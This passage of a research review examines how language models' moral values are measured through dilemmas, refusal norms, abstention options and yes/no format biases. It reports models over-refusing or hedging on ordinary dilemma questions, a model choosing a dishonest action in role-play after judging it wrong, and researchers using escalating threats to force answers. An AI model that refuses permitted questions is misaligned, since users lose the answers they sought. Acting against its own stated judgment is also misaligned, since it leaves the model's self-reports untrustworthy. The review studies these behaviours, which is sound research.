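If t is 1, a model with v × e = 1 and c = 0 has the same weight as one with v × e = 0.2 and c = 0.8. The first favors safe drugs only because it expects them to keep patients healthy, while the second would favor a safer drug even if outcomes were nearly the same. A fitted weight therefore measures a value only if the researcher knows what the model expects the attribute to do.

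In this experiment the prompt stated the goal, so a model that followed it closely would have c = 0. Differences between models would then reflect their beliefs about drugs or their reading of "outcome", which could mean survival or quality of life. A researcher could check whether c is small by stating in the prompt how much each level of safety changes five-year survival, then varying that figure. If the weight on safety falls to zero as the figure does, c is probably small.

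### Changing the consequences and the people involved

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, edited the harder dilemmas in MoralChoice to see what would make models break a rule. They produced three kinds of variation from 302 base scenarios. The first stated the benefit of breaking the rule, for example "to prevent greater loss of life". The second described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as "your family".

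In the base scenarios, 19 of 22 models usually followed the rule. All three variations made rule-breaking more common in nearly every model, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect. In a survey of 132 people that covered 20 of the scenarios, spelling out the benefit had the smallest effect (8 points), and people shifted most when the victims were close to them (12 points).

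Models that seldom broke rules shifted by about as many percentage points as the others, so Sauter and Schirmer conclude that sensitivity to context is independent of a model's starting point. That conclusion depends on measuring shifts in percentage points rather than log-odds. A rise from 5% to 15% is a change of 1.2 in log-odds, compared with 0.4 for a rise from 45% to 55%. Under the break-even formula, the same shift in points can therefore mean a larger change in what drives the choice for a model that starts near zero. This conversion is only rough because the reported figures are averages over many scenarios.

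The researchers tried to keep the outcomes fixed and change only their emphasis. But if a model was unsure that killing the gang leader would free the hostages, the phrase "to prevent greater loss of life" might raise p, its believed chance of rescue. The higher p could then change the model's choice while its weight on killing stayed the same. Screams might likewise suggest that the danger is immediate. These are possible failures of information equivalence, and asking the model about the chance of rescue in each version could detect them.

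Replacing strangers with family is less likely to change the outcome the model expects, since killing the leader should work equally well whoever the hostages are. But a language model has no family, so it has to answer for a character who has one, and may be predicting what such a person would do.

### Short answers and long ones

Several of these estimates come from single-letter replies, and models may express different values when they write at length. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire if they could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases, so the short answers predicted the open-ended ones to some extent but were often wrong about a particular reply.

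In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), five models including GPT-4o compared cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a rationale before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. By contrast, Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they turned on extended reasoning, and Trhlik and colleagues found the same broad patterns whether models replied with a single letter or used up to 768 tokens of reasoning.

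A model with one set of values may still give different short and long answers. While writing a long answer about the hostages, it may work out that killing the leader would provoke the gang, and so change its belief about the rescue. The probabilities in Smolin and Wilder's study similarly changed with the reasoning before them.

### Judging an act and doing it

People's hypothetical choices can differ from their real ones. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that five caged mice were about to receive a painful electric shock. Participants could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse in another cage instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Eighty-four percent of the people who faced the cages pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. Participants' answers to standard dilemmas did not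 predict whether they pressed the button.

Participants may have cared more about the five mice when the animals were in the room, which would be a difference in values. Some may have doubted that a university would really hurt the animals, which is a difference in beliefs. People answering on paper may also have been following a norm about what a decent person ought to say. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

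*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what language models judge to be right with what they choose to do, using 248 scenarios with a temptation to break a norm. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average waiting time, which is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, and one of her options is to enter 29. In one conversation, the model reads about Dana and says which option is right. In another, it reads "You are Dana" and chooses from the same options.

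OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when answering as Dana, it entered the false figure in 20 of 32 replies. Across the scenarios that passed screening, about one time in five it took an action it had judged to be wrong.

The two conversations differed in format as well as in role. The model could reason before judging but had to choose an action with a single letter, and this difference alone might create a gap between its judgments and its actions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote a second version of each scenario that removed the temptation but kept the same formats. The gap was smaller in these versions, so format can't account for all of it. The choices are still hypothetical, since the model was acting in the role of Dana and no hospital received a false report.

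Whether a gap appeared depended on post-training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another assistant, Tulu 3, start from the same pretrained model, but only Meta's version had a detectable gap. Models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, so different knowledge about hospitals or bonuses is unlikely to explain this result. The comparison doesn't show whether post-training changed how much weight the model gives to honesty, how it plays a character, or which stock answer it gives when asked what is right.

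In both models with a gap, reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced violations more than an equally long task with no moral content. In another set of scenarios, where following a written approval rule would harm somebody who wasn't present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule and away from protecting that person. This fits a trained tendency to follow stated rules better than it fits the model remembering a concern about harm.

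A researcher could investigate Dana's case by asking the model, in both roles, how likely the state board is to notice a false figure and how likely the jobs are to disappear without the bonus. If the model gives a lower probability of detection when it plays Dana, part of the gap may come from a difference in belief. If the probabilities match, the researcher could keep three jobs at risk but make none of them Dana's. A smaller gap would then suggest that the model gives Dana's own interests extra weight when it plays her. It would still be unclear whether that weight is the model's own or reflects its prediction of how a frightened employee would act, so the researcher should also ask, in the third person, what Dana would probably do. If the model predicts that she would enter 29 minutes, its "action" may accurately continue her story rather than depart from its own judgment.

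## How refusal norms enter the answer

A model can follow a rule about how to answer moral questions without visibly refusing to answer them. If it says that Dana should report the true waiting time, it may be ranking her options, or it may be giving the reply its developer trained it to give to any question about falsifying records. An outright refusal is easier to notice, but it gives the researcher no answer from which to infer a value.

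### Four ways of not saying yes

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as a refusal if the model declines all or part of what it takes the user to be asking for. This definition covers many kinds of reply. The invented replies below all avoid endorsing the shove in the footbridge case but differ in how much they reveal.

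| Kind of reply | Example | What it shows about the model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | "I can't help with this." | Nothing |
| Hedge | "There's no clear answer, but I lean against pushing him." | A weak preference |
| Balanced non-answer | "Utilitarians would push him, and many others would not." | Perhaps that the options are close, perhaps nothing |
| Cautious no | "No. Never push anyone. Call the emergency services." | A ranking, or a stock reply that resembles one |

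The cautious no causes the most trouble because anyone sorting the replies will count it as a clear answer. The example reads like advice to someone on a real bridge, which suggests that a norm about dangerous situations produced it. But a model that gives great weight to not killing could write the same words.

Balanced replies can also mislead. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, gives the example of a scholarship that could go to a student with better grades or to one in greater financial need. Nothing in the question determines which matters more, so a model has to add a criterion, decline, or answer conditionally ("if the scholarship rewards merit, choose A"). Venugopal counts any criterion that the user hasn't supplied or justified as a bias, and points out that "both options are equally good" is an unsupported claim too. But a researcher measuring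 values wants to find out which criterion the model adds. A conditional answer may be the best reply to a user, but the researcher can't learn from it how the model weighs merit against need.

Some refusals may come from separate filters that companies run to stop text before it reaches the user, rather than from safeguards built into the model. Dai and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce passages from Wikipedia on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and some changed without announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing passages about Israel much more often, and in early September GPT-5 started refusing some about abortion medication. Reproducing an encyclopedia passage requires no opinion, so these refusals were reactions to the topic rather than answers to a moral question.

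### What developers have published

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five underlying values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Under the Spec, models should still approach contested questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not infer that they want one merely from its prediction of what they would like to hear.

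It is unclear how this default applies to a dilemma. If "Should I push him? Answer yes or no" counts as a request to take a side, a model following the Spec should answer it. If it counts as an ordinary question about a contested matter, the model could set out the considerations and leave the choice to the user. A researcher can reduce the ambiguity by asking explicitly for the model's own view.

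Rules about harm may also affect the answer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Users can override many of the defaults, but nobody can override "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions, including one on behaviour that could cause direct physical harm to people. When two root-level principles conflict, the model "should default to inaction". OpenAI wrote this to settle conflicts between its own rules, but a model that extended it to trolley cases would choose neither to pull the switch nor to push the man off the footbridge, however many people were on the track. Its answers would look like a firm belief that killing is worse than letting die.

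In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions of the Model Spec line by line and finds the hierarchy of rules fundamentally unchanged. The new version includes a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. A researcher who turned the footbridge case into a simulated task, with a tool for pushing the man, might therefore invoke a norm that doesn't apply to the written story.

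Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models states how they should act and why. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. If post-training succeeds in giving a model a character, the model may decide case by case how much of an opinion to offer, and researchers will find it harder to predict from the document which dilemmas the model will decline to answer.

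These documents describe what developers are aiming for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The documents are a good source of hypotheses about which norm might be affecting an answer, but only an experiment can show whether it is.

### The trolley case under four wordings

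The best evidence that refusal norms can distort a study of moral values comes from a failed replication. In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They found that o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers, meaning ones that accept a death to prevent several others, and took this as clear evidence that reasoning makes language models more utilitarian.

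Himmelreich repeated Pfeffer and colleagues' study in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, since OpenAI had retired o1-mini. The reasoning models again answered yes more often than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering and wasn't in the original study, answered yes to pulling the lever 99% of the time. Reasoning therefore can't be what makes a model answer yes.

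Comparing the four wordings then suggested why GPT-4o was the exception. The original wording names the trolley problem without describing it and asks "Should I?" The table gives the percentage of all replies that were "yes".

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| Scenario described | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
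| "Is it morally permissible?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

On the original prompt, GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in 14% of replies and no in 17%. It refused in 21% and discussed the dilemma without clearly answering in 48%, so its low rate of yes answers came mostly from refusals and indecision rather than a firm objection. When Himmelreich described the scenario or asked about permissibility, almost every reply was a yes. He concludes that all four models are utilitarian by default in this case, and that GPT-4o's refusals and indecision had hidden this.

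Refusals and indecision can't be the whole explanation, however. If every reply that refused or failed to give a clear answer had been a yes, GPT-4o's rate on the original prompt would have been 83%, still well below 99%. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large with 100 replies for each wording, so the original wording also turned some yeses into noes. Those may have been cautious noes, produced by the same norm as the refusals, or sincere answers to a different question.

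The results also changed over time. On 5 March, 30% of GPT-4o's replies to the original prompt were yes. Nine days later, with the same model version, prompt and settings, 14% were. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed a safety filter outside the model, though he can't rule out other changes to the system that serves it. If the model itself didn't change, the drop can't have come from a change in what it had learned about the value of lives. Each reply from OpenAI comes with a code that identifies the system's configuration. Himmelreich didn't record it, but he recommends that future studies do.

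### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's refusals to the advisory wording. "Should I pull the lever?" asks for advice, while "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" asks for a judgment, and a refusal norm might apply only to advice.

But the two questions also differ in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. Thomson argued that a passer-by may throw the switch, which leaves open whether they may also decline to. A respondent who agreed could consistently answer yes to the question about permissibility and no to "Should I?" without following any refusal norm. Comparing answers to the two prompts therefore can't show whether a model holds that moral view or follows a norm against giving advice.

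The version that describes the scenario is a more serious difficulty for Himmelreich's explanation. By his account, it replaced only the opening, "You know the Trolley Problem", with a full description, so it apparently still asked "Should I pull the lever?" Yet GPT-4o answered yes every time. An advisory question therefore isn't enough to make GPT-4o refuse. It seems to have refused only when the prompt named a famous problem without describing it.

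One possible reason is that the name brings up a philosophical debate, and a model may have learned to present both sides. A description presents a case with particular people, which may make the answer seem more obvious. Another possible reason is that the name doesn't specify the facts. Philosophers have written many trolley problems, and a model that doesn't know which one the user means has a reason to hedge that is unrelated to violence or advice. The description would remove that uncertainty. If this second explanation is right, some answers are missing because the model lacks beliefs about the facts of the case, and the researcher would be wrong to attribute them to a norm.

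Two further prompts, both using the bare name, would help. "Should the bystander pull the lever?" uses "should" without asking for advice to the user. "Is it morally permissible for me to pull the lever?" asks about permissibility in the user's own case. If GPT-4o has a norm against advising users, it should answer the question about the bystander and decline the personal one. If it distinguishes what is permissible from what one should do, it should answer both, but say yes less often about the bystander. If the bare name makes it hedge about anything practical, both questions about what to do may get unclear answers.

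### The footbridge case

In the footbridge case, the rewordings did not make the models' answers converge. The table gives the percentage of yes answers to pushing the person. Outright refusals by the reasoning models are in brackets where Himmelreich reports them.

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7 | 2 (86 refused) | 5 (55 refused) |
| "No or Yes" | 0 | 0 | 2 (52 refused) | 6 (28 refused) |
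| Scenario described | 0 | 0 | 71 (0 refused) | 43 (30 refused) |
| "Is it morally permissible?" | 0 | 92 | 53 (0 refused) | 9 |

Here GPT-4o hardly ever refused. It answered no in 97% to 100% of replies to every version, including the description that had produced 100 yeses in the trolley case. The absence of refusals doesn't rule out a norm against endorsing violence. A model only needs to refuse if its answer would otherwise break the norm, and this norm permits "no". We would therefore expect few refusals from a model with such a norm as well as from one that objects to the shove. GPT-4o may also have doubted that the shove would work, since Himmelreich didn't ask how likely the rescue was.

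A refusal norm clearly hid o3-mini's tendency to say yes. The model refused 86% of the original prompts but none of the described ones, and it said yes to 71% of those. A study that used only the original prompt would have put its yes rate at 2%. For o3, the two versions that reduced refusals gave conflicting results. It said yes to 43% of the described prompts but to only 9% of the questions about permissibility, which it seldom refused. If anything, one would expect more people to call an act permissible than to recommend it. The description may have made the rescue more believable by giving details that the name leaves out, but this is a guess.

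GPT-4o-mini did the opposite, calling the shove permissible in 92% of replies while almost never recommending it. This probably isn't a coherent view, although it could be. In the trolley case, the model still answered "yes" when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may reflect a bias toward the word "yes" more than a view about rights.

All of these models are old and come from OpenAI, so the results don't show how a current model would answer. They do show that measuring a model with a single wording can give a result that is off by 70 percentage points or more.

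### Treating refusals as missing answers

A researcher who can't prevent refusals has to decide what to do with them. Himmelreich insists that they belong in the analysis. One way to include them is to treat each as a missing answer and calculate how much the missing answers could change the results. Manski, who urged economists to ask people for their probabilities, also developed this approach.

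Let y be the share of clear yeses, m the share of replies with no clear answer, and q the unknown share of those replies that would have been yeses if the model had answered. Then

yes rate if the model always answered = y + m × q.

For GPT-4o's replies to the original trolley prompt, y is 14% and m is 69%. Since q is between 0 and 1, the rate is between 14% and 83%. Any single figure depends on an assumption about q.

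| What the researcher does with the 69% | Assumed share of yeses among them | Resulting yes rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as noes | 0% | 14% |
| Drops them | 45% | 45% |
| Counts them as yeses | 100% | 83% |

Dropping the unclear replies assumes that they would have split in the same way as the clear ones, 14 to 17. That would be reasonable if the model refused at random, for instance because of a technical fault. But a refusal norm that forbids endorsing violence will block more yeses than noes, so the clear answers will make the model look more averse to killing than it is.

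The range also doesn't account for sampling error. With 100 replies, each end is uncertain by about seven percentage points, so a cautious researcher would report roughly 7% to 90%.

Reading the unclear replies is the most direct of several ways to narrow the range. Suppose that, of the 48 replies that discuss the dilemma without clearly answering, 30 lean towards pulling the lever, 10 lean against it and 8 do neither. Counting the leanings as answers gives 44 yeses, 27 noes and 29 missing, so the range shrinks to between 44% and 73%. At least two people should sort the replies independently, because it is easy to find a lean in a reply that has none.

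An assumption about the refusal norm can also narrow the range. If the norm blocks yeses at least as often as noes, then yeses make up at least as large a share of the missing replies as of the clear ones, and the rate is between 45% and 83%. This range is only as reliable as the assumption.

It also helps to find a change that affects how often the model refuses but not which option it prefers. Himmelreich's reversal of "Yes or No" may be roughly such a change. In the footbridge case, o3 gave 5 yeses, 40 noes and 55 refusals in the original order, so it would say yes between 5% and 60% of the time if it never refused. With the order reversed, it gave 6 yeses, 66 noes and 28 refusals, so the range is 6% to 34%. If the order doesn't affect which answer o3 prefers, both ranges apply to the same rate, which must lie between 6% and 34%. The same reasoning narrows o3-mini's range from 2–88% to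 2–54%.

These figures also do not support the assumption that the norm mainly blocks yeses. When the order of the options was reversed, o3's refusals fell by 27 and its noes rose by 26, so nearly all the answers that replaced refusals were noes. For o3-mini, all 34 were. However, the order of the options can influence the answers themselves, and a model that favours whichever word comes first would produce a similar pattern.

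Missing answers distort results more when their number changes across the experiment. Suppose a model sees the footbridge case with five people on the track and again with fifty. In the first version it gives 10 yeses, 30 noes and 60 refusals, and in the second 10 yeses, 10 noes and 80 refusals. The number of yeses stays the same, but 20 noes have become refusals, perhaps because a larger disaster looks more like a topic to avoid. If the researcher drops the refusals, the yes rate rises from 25% to 50%, and the model seems to care about the number of lives. Counting each refusal as a possible yes or no gives ranges of 10–70% and 10–90%, which are compatible with no effect.

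Any estimate of how often a model would say yes if it always answered needs to specify what makes it answer. A person who skips a survey question usually has an answer and keeps it private, but when a model refuses, there may be no answer until something makes it give one, and different ways of doing so may lead to different answers. For o3-mini, describing the footbridge scenario and asking about permissibility each removed the refusals, but the first gave 71% yes answers and the second gave 53%.

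### Giving the model a way to abstain

Forcing a choice between two options may itself cause refusals if there is no other way to express indecision. Researchers can test this by adding an option to abstain.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, did this with cases in which two patients need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol use or number of dependents. An earlier study had asked people about the same 14 pairs. The researchers tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Gemini. When the only options were the two patients, 17% of human answers went against the majority choice for that pair, while the figure for each model was between 0.2% and 6%.

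When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than any other model but much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models still seldom abstained, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models could see their own earlier answers in the conversation, so choosing a patient early on may have made them more likely to keep choosing one.

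GPT-4o was tested in both this study and Himmelreich's. It rarely abstained on questions about kidneys, but gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies about the trolley lever. A general tendency to be undecided in moral conflicts is therefore unlikely to explain its lack of clear answers about the trolley. Something about that question must have mattered, although the studies also differed in subject and format.

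An abstention option is more informative if its wording matches one possible reason for abstaining. Flipping a coin is itself a decision, and a model could choose it because it treats chance as the fairest way to allocate a kidney. "I need more information" suggests that the model lacks relevant beliefs, while "too similar" suggests that its values nearly balance. None of the options Dickerson and colleagues offered would fit a refusal norm. A researcher could add "I would rather not answer this kind of question" and check whether the model chooses it where it previously refused. If the model chooses the coin instead, it was probably undecided, or choosing the coin was an acceptable way to comply with the norm.

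Training can make models abstain more often without teaching them when people abstain. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller open models on about 4,000 decisions from 132 people, who sometimes chose to flip a coin instead of picking an option. Before the training, none of the models chose the coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked an option, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A refusal norm acquired through post-training might be misplaced in the same way, so researchers shouldn't assume that the dilemmas a model declines are harder than the ones it answers.

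### Is a refusal norm itself a value?

Separating norms from values assumes that they differ, which some writers would dispute. Dai and colleagues argue that refusals embed moral judgments that a model has learned or that developers have programmed into it. OpenAI made a similar point in an earlier version of its Model Spec, which, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, stated that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

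A doctor may decline to tell a patient how to vote because she thinks patients should make up their own minds and that her authority in the consulting room makes it wrong to influence them. The current Model Spec gives similar reasons for restraint. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". If a model has learned to decline because it gives weight to people's independence, its refusals express a value, and a researcher who removes them from the data loses evidence of that value.

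There are also good reasons to keep refusal norms separate from values. OpenAI lets users override many of its models' defaults with an instruction. If a model stops being reticent when the user asks for its opinion, its earlier reticence is not evidence of how much weight it gives to the man's life. GPT-4o's answers changed within nine days although the model version stayed the same, which is easier to explain as a change in a rule or filter than as a change in values. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, also suggests that judging something harmful and declining to answer are separable processes.

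Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different values. A weight on killing concerns what happens to the man on the footbridge, while a weight on people's independence concerns how the model's opinion affects the user. In the formula for choice, the norm term d would then stand for the value the model places on answering. The researcher still has to separate d from w, the weight on killing, since calling both of them values doesn't make a refusal evidence about w.

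An experiment can test whether the norm is a value in this fuller sense or only a rule. A researcher could tell the model in one version that the user will vote on a hospital's ethics committee tomorrow and will follow the model's advice, and in another that the user has already written down an answer and only wants to compare. A model that declines out of concern for the user's independence should refuse more often in the first version, because its answer would influence someone, while a model following a rule triggered by the topic should refuse equally often in both. The versions need the same dilemma and the same final question, and the researcher should check that mentioning a hospital doesn't also make the dilemma seem more real.

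### Absolute constraints and absolute rules

The hardest models to tell apart are one that treats killing as absolutely forbidden and one with an absolute rule against endorsing it. Many moral philosophers defend the first kind of constraint, under which no number of lives would justify the shove. In the formula, the first model has an infinite w, and the second has a d of minus infinity. Both answer no whether five people or five million are on the track, and whether the rescue is certain or hopeless. Neither has a break-even number that experiments varying lives and probabilities could measure.

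GPT-4o's answers to the footbridge case look like this, although Himmelreich didn't vary the number of people. In his trolley results, the model recommended pulling the lever in 100% of replies to the described version, so it has no absolute constraint against causing a death and no absolute rule against endorsing one. It may still have a constraint against using somebody as a means of rescue, or a rule against endorsing anything that resembles an assault.

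To distinguish a constraint against killing from a rule that responds to violent wording, a researcher has to vary the killing and the wording separately. One scenario can describe a killing in bland language, for example as a change to a ventilation system that will stop a runaway train and suffocate a maintenance worker whose body is needed to block an air duct. The constraint should still apply here, but the wording rule may not. Another scenario can use violent language about something harmless, such as hurling a lifelike dummy off the bridge to crash onto the track. The constraint allows this, but the wording rule might not. A model that answers no to the bland killing and yes to the violently worded rescue is behaving as though the killing itself matters.

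This works only if the rule is crude. Post-training may have taught the model to recognise killing however the scenario describes it, in which case the rule and the constraint would give the same answers in both cases. The researcher could then compare what the model says with what it does. A rule about endorsement applies to replies to a user, so a model that follows only such a rule might refuse to recommend the shove but carry out an equivalent act in a simulated task. A model with a constraint should refuse to do either. The tests with Mythos 5 showed that what models say about harmful acts can differ considerably from what they do.

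But OpenAI's root-level rules also cover what its models do. Suppose a model recognises killing under any description, never endorses it, never does it in a simulated task, and applies the same standard to judging other people. One could say that its developer trained it to follow an absolute rule or gave it an absolute constraint, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every case a researcher could construct. An interpretationist like Dennett would see no further fact to discover. A realist might look for one inside the model, for example by checking whether it represents the man's death as bad or only the question as off limits.

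## How the response format changes the answer

If a researcher asks "Would you push him? Answer yes or no" and a model replies "no", the model may be rejecting the push, but it may also tend to choose the word "no" or the last option, whatever its verdict on pushing. Repeating the question doesn't separate these explanations, because rejecting the push always means answering "no", which is always listed last. The researcher has to vary the wording so that "yes" sometimes supports pushing and sometimes opposes it, and vary the order so that each word sometimes comes last.

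### Forcing a choice

Researchers often make models choose from a fixed set of answers because models otherwise avoid choosing. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied this with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 political and moral statements with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. They gave ten models the statements and options without telling them they had to choose. Four models, including three of the four GPT models, never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for only 76% of the statements. Of 100 sampled invalid replies, 95% emphasised that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63% argued both sides, but only 6% refused outright.

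Röttger and colleagues then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not comply. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering once the threats appeared. The amount of pressure a researcher applies therefore affects which models seem to have opinions.

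The forced answers were also unstable. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. These models are old, but forced answers are still hard to interpret. If a model would normally set out both sides, its forced choice may reflect a slight preference or only a bias introduced by the format.

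### Saying no and doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in three studies. The first used 22 scenarios and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen of the scenarios were moral dilemmas and nine set self-interest against the common good, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

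In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. The same tendency appeared when the choice was between helping oneself and helping others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. People chose it about half the time in both cases. Omission bias is psychologists' term for preferring harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action.

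Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, also found a yes-no bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so reversing the question also reversed their advice. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, rewording a question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

The biases probably come from post-training. In a fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly. The base model didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments.

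In the footbridge case, refusing to push is both a "no" and a decision to do nothing, so a preference for saying "no" and a preference for inaction both favour it. Rewording the question can cancel only the preference for "no". The preference for inaction may be a value, since many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, or it may come from a norm like OpenAI's rule about defaulting to inaction. In either case, it is part of the model's verdict rather than an effect of the response format.

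### Flip pairs

In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) investigated what the bias consists of by giving 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Running the models with different reasoning settings gave 23 configurations, which answered 1,353,104 prompts in total. Nineteen of the dilemmas came word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

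The basic tool is a flip pair, two prompts that are identical except for one word. For the footbridge case, they would be "Do you approve of pushing the man?" and "Do you oppose pushing the man?" Let p₊ be the share of replies that favour pushing when this takes a "yes", and p₋ the share that favour it when this takes a "no". Then

stance z = p₊ + p₋ − 1,

bias b = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose a model says it approves of pushing in 90% of replies to the first question and says it doesn't oppose pushing in 30% of replies to the second. Then p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.3, so z = 0.2 and b = 0.6. The model leans slightly towards pushing (0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1) and strongly towards the word "yes". A researcher would report 90% support for pushing after asking only the first question, but 30% after asking only the second.

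The pair also helps detect a crude refusal norm. A model that has learned to say "no" to any question about violence will deny both approving of pushing and opposing it, which gives a large negative b. But a model with a norm against endorsing violence in any wording will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. This lowers z just as a heavy weight on killing would, so the pair can't distinguish the two.

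### Word, position and verdict

The bias b still combines a preference for the word with a preference for its position. Huang therefore repeated each pair with "no" printed first. Changing the order reverses the sign of a bias toward the last option, but not of a bias toward the word "no". The average of the two biases therefore measures the preference for the word, and half their difference measures the preference for the position.

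A third possibility is that a model favours the affirmative or negative verdict itself. To test this, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and independently varied the question, the meaning of the labels and their order. The table shows the results for two models without extended reasoning. In the first three rows, a negative value indicates a pull towards "no" when it comes last. A positive value in the bottom row indicates a pull towards the affirmative verdict.

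| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Bias with "yes or no" in that order | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to the position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Pull towards the affirmative verdict, with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias of −0.91 is close to the limit of −1. The model favoured the drastic option in at most 9% of replies when that meant answering "yes" and in at least 91% when it meant answering "no", so its replies in this format are almost no guide to its stance. However, the exact figure is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because only 43% of the planned sets of matched prompts had a complete set of readable answers for this configuration.

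When it answered with letters, Sonnet 4.5 had no clear preference for either verdict, but it favoured "B" over "A" by 0.40 in the 11 dilemmas with complete data. Neutral labels can evidently introduce their own bias, so researchers also have to swap which label stands for which verdict.

GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased when it answered "yes" or "no", but when it answered with letters it tended to affirm whatever the question asked. One explanation is that a bias towards affirming and a bias towards the word "no" cancelled out in the yes/no format. The bias towards affirming also appeared with the labels 1 and 2 and with plus and minus signs. It fell to 0.22 when the model reasoned at length.

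The affirmative pull depends on how the question is reversed. In a further experiment, Huang reversed it by asking about the alternative action instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict then shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, which is not clearly different from zero. Its pull towards the word "no" grew from 0.03 to 0.29, as one would expect if the two pulls had been cancelling out before. Perhaps when there are reasons on both sides, a model will affirm both that it approves of an action and that it opposes it, but won't affirm two incompatible actions. Huang's calculation treats approving and opposing as exact opposites, but a torn or indifferent respondent may not.

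Extended reasoning reduced the largest biases. It moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the preference for the last position, but the preference for the word "no" remained.

### Bias near a tie

A format bias has most influence when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s),

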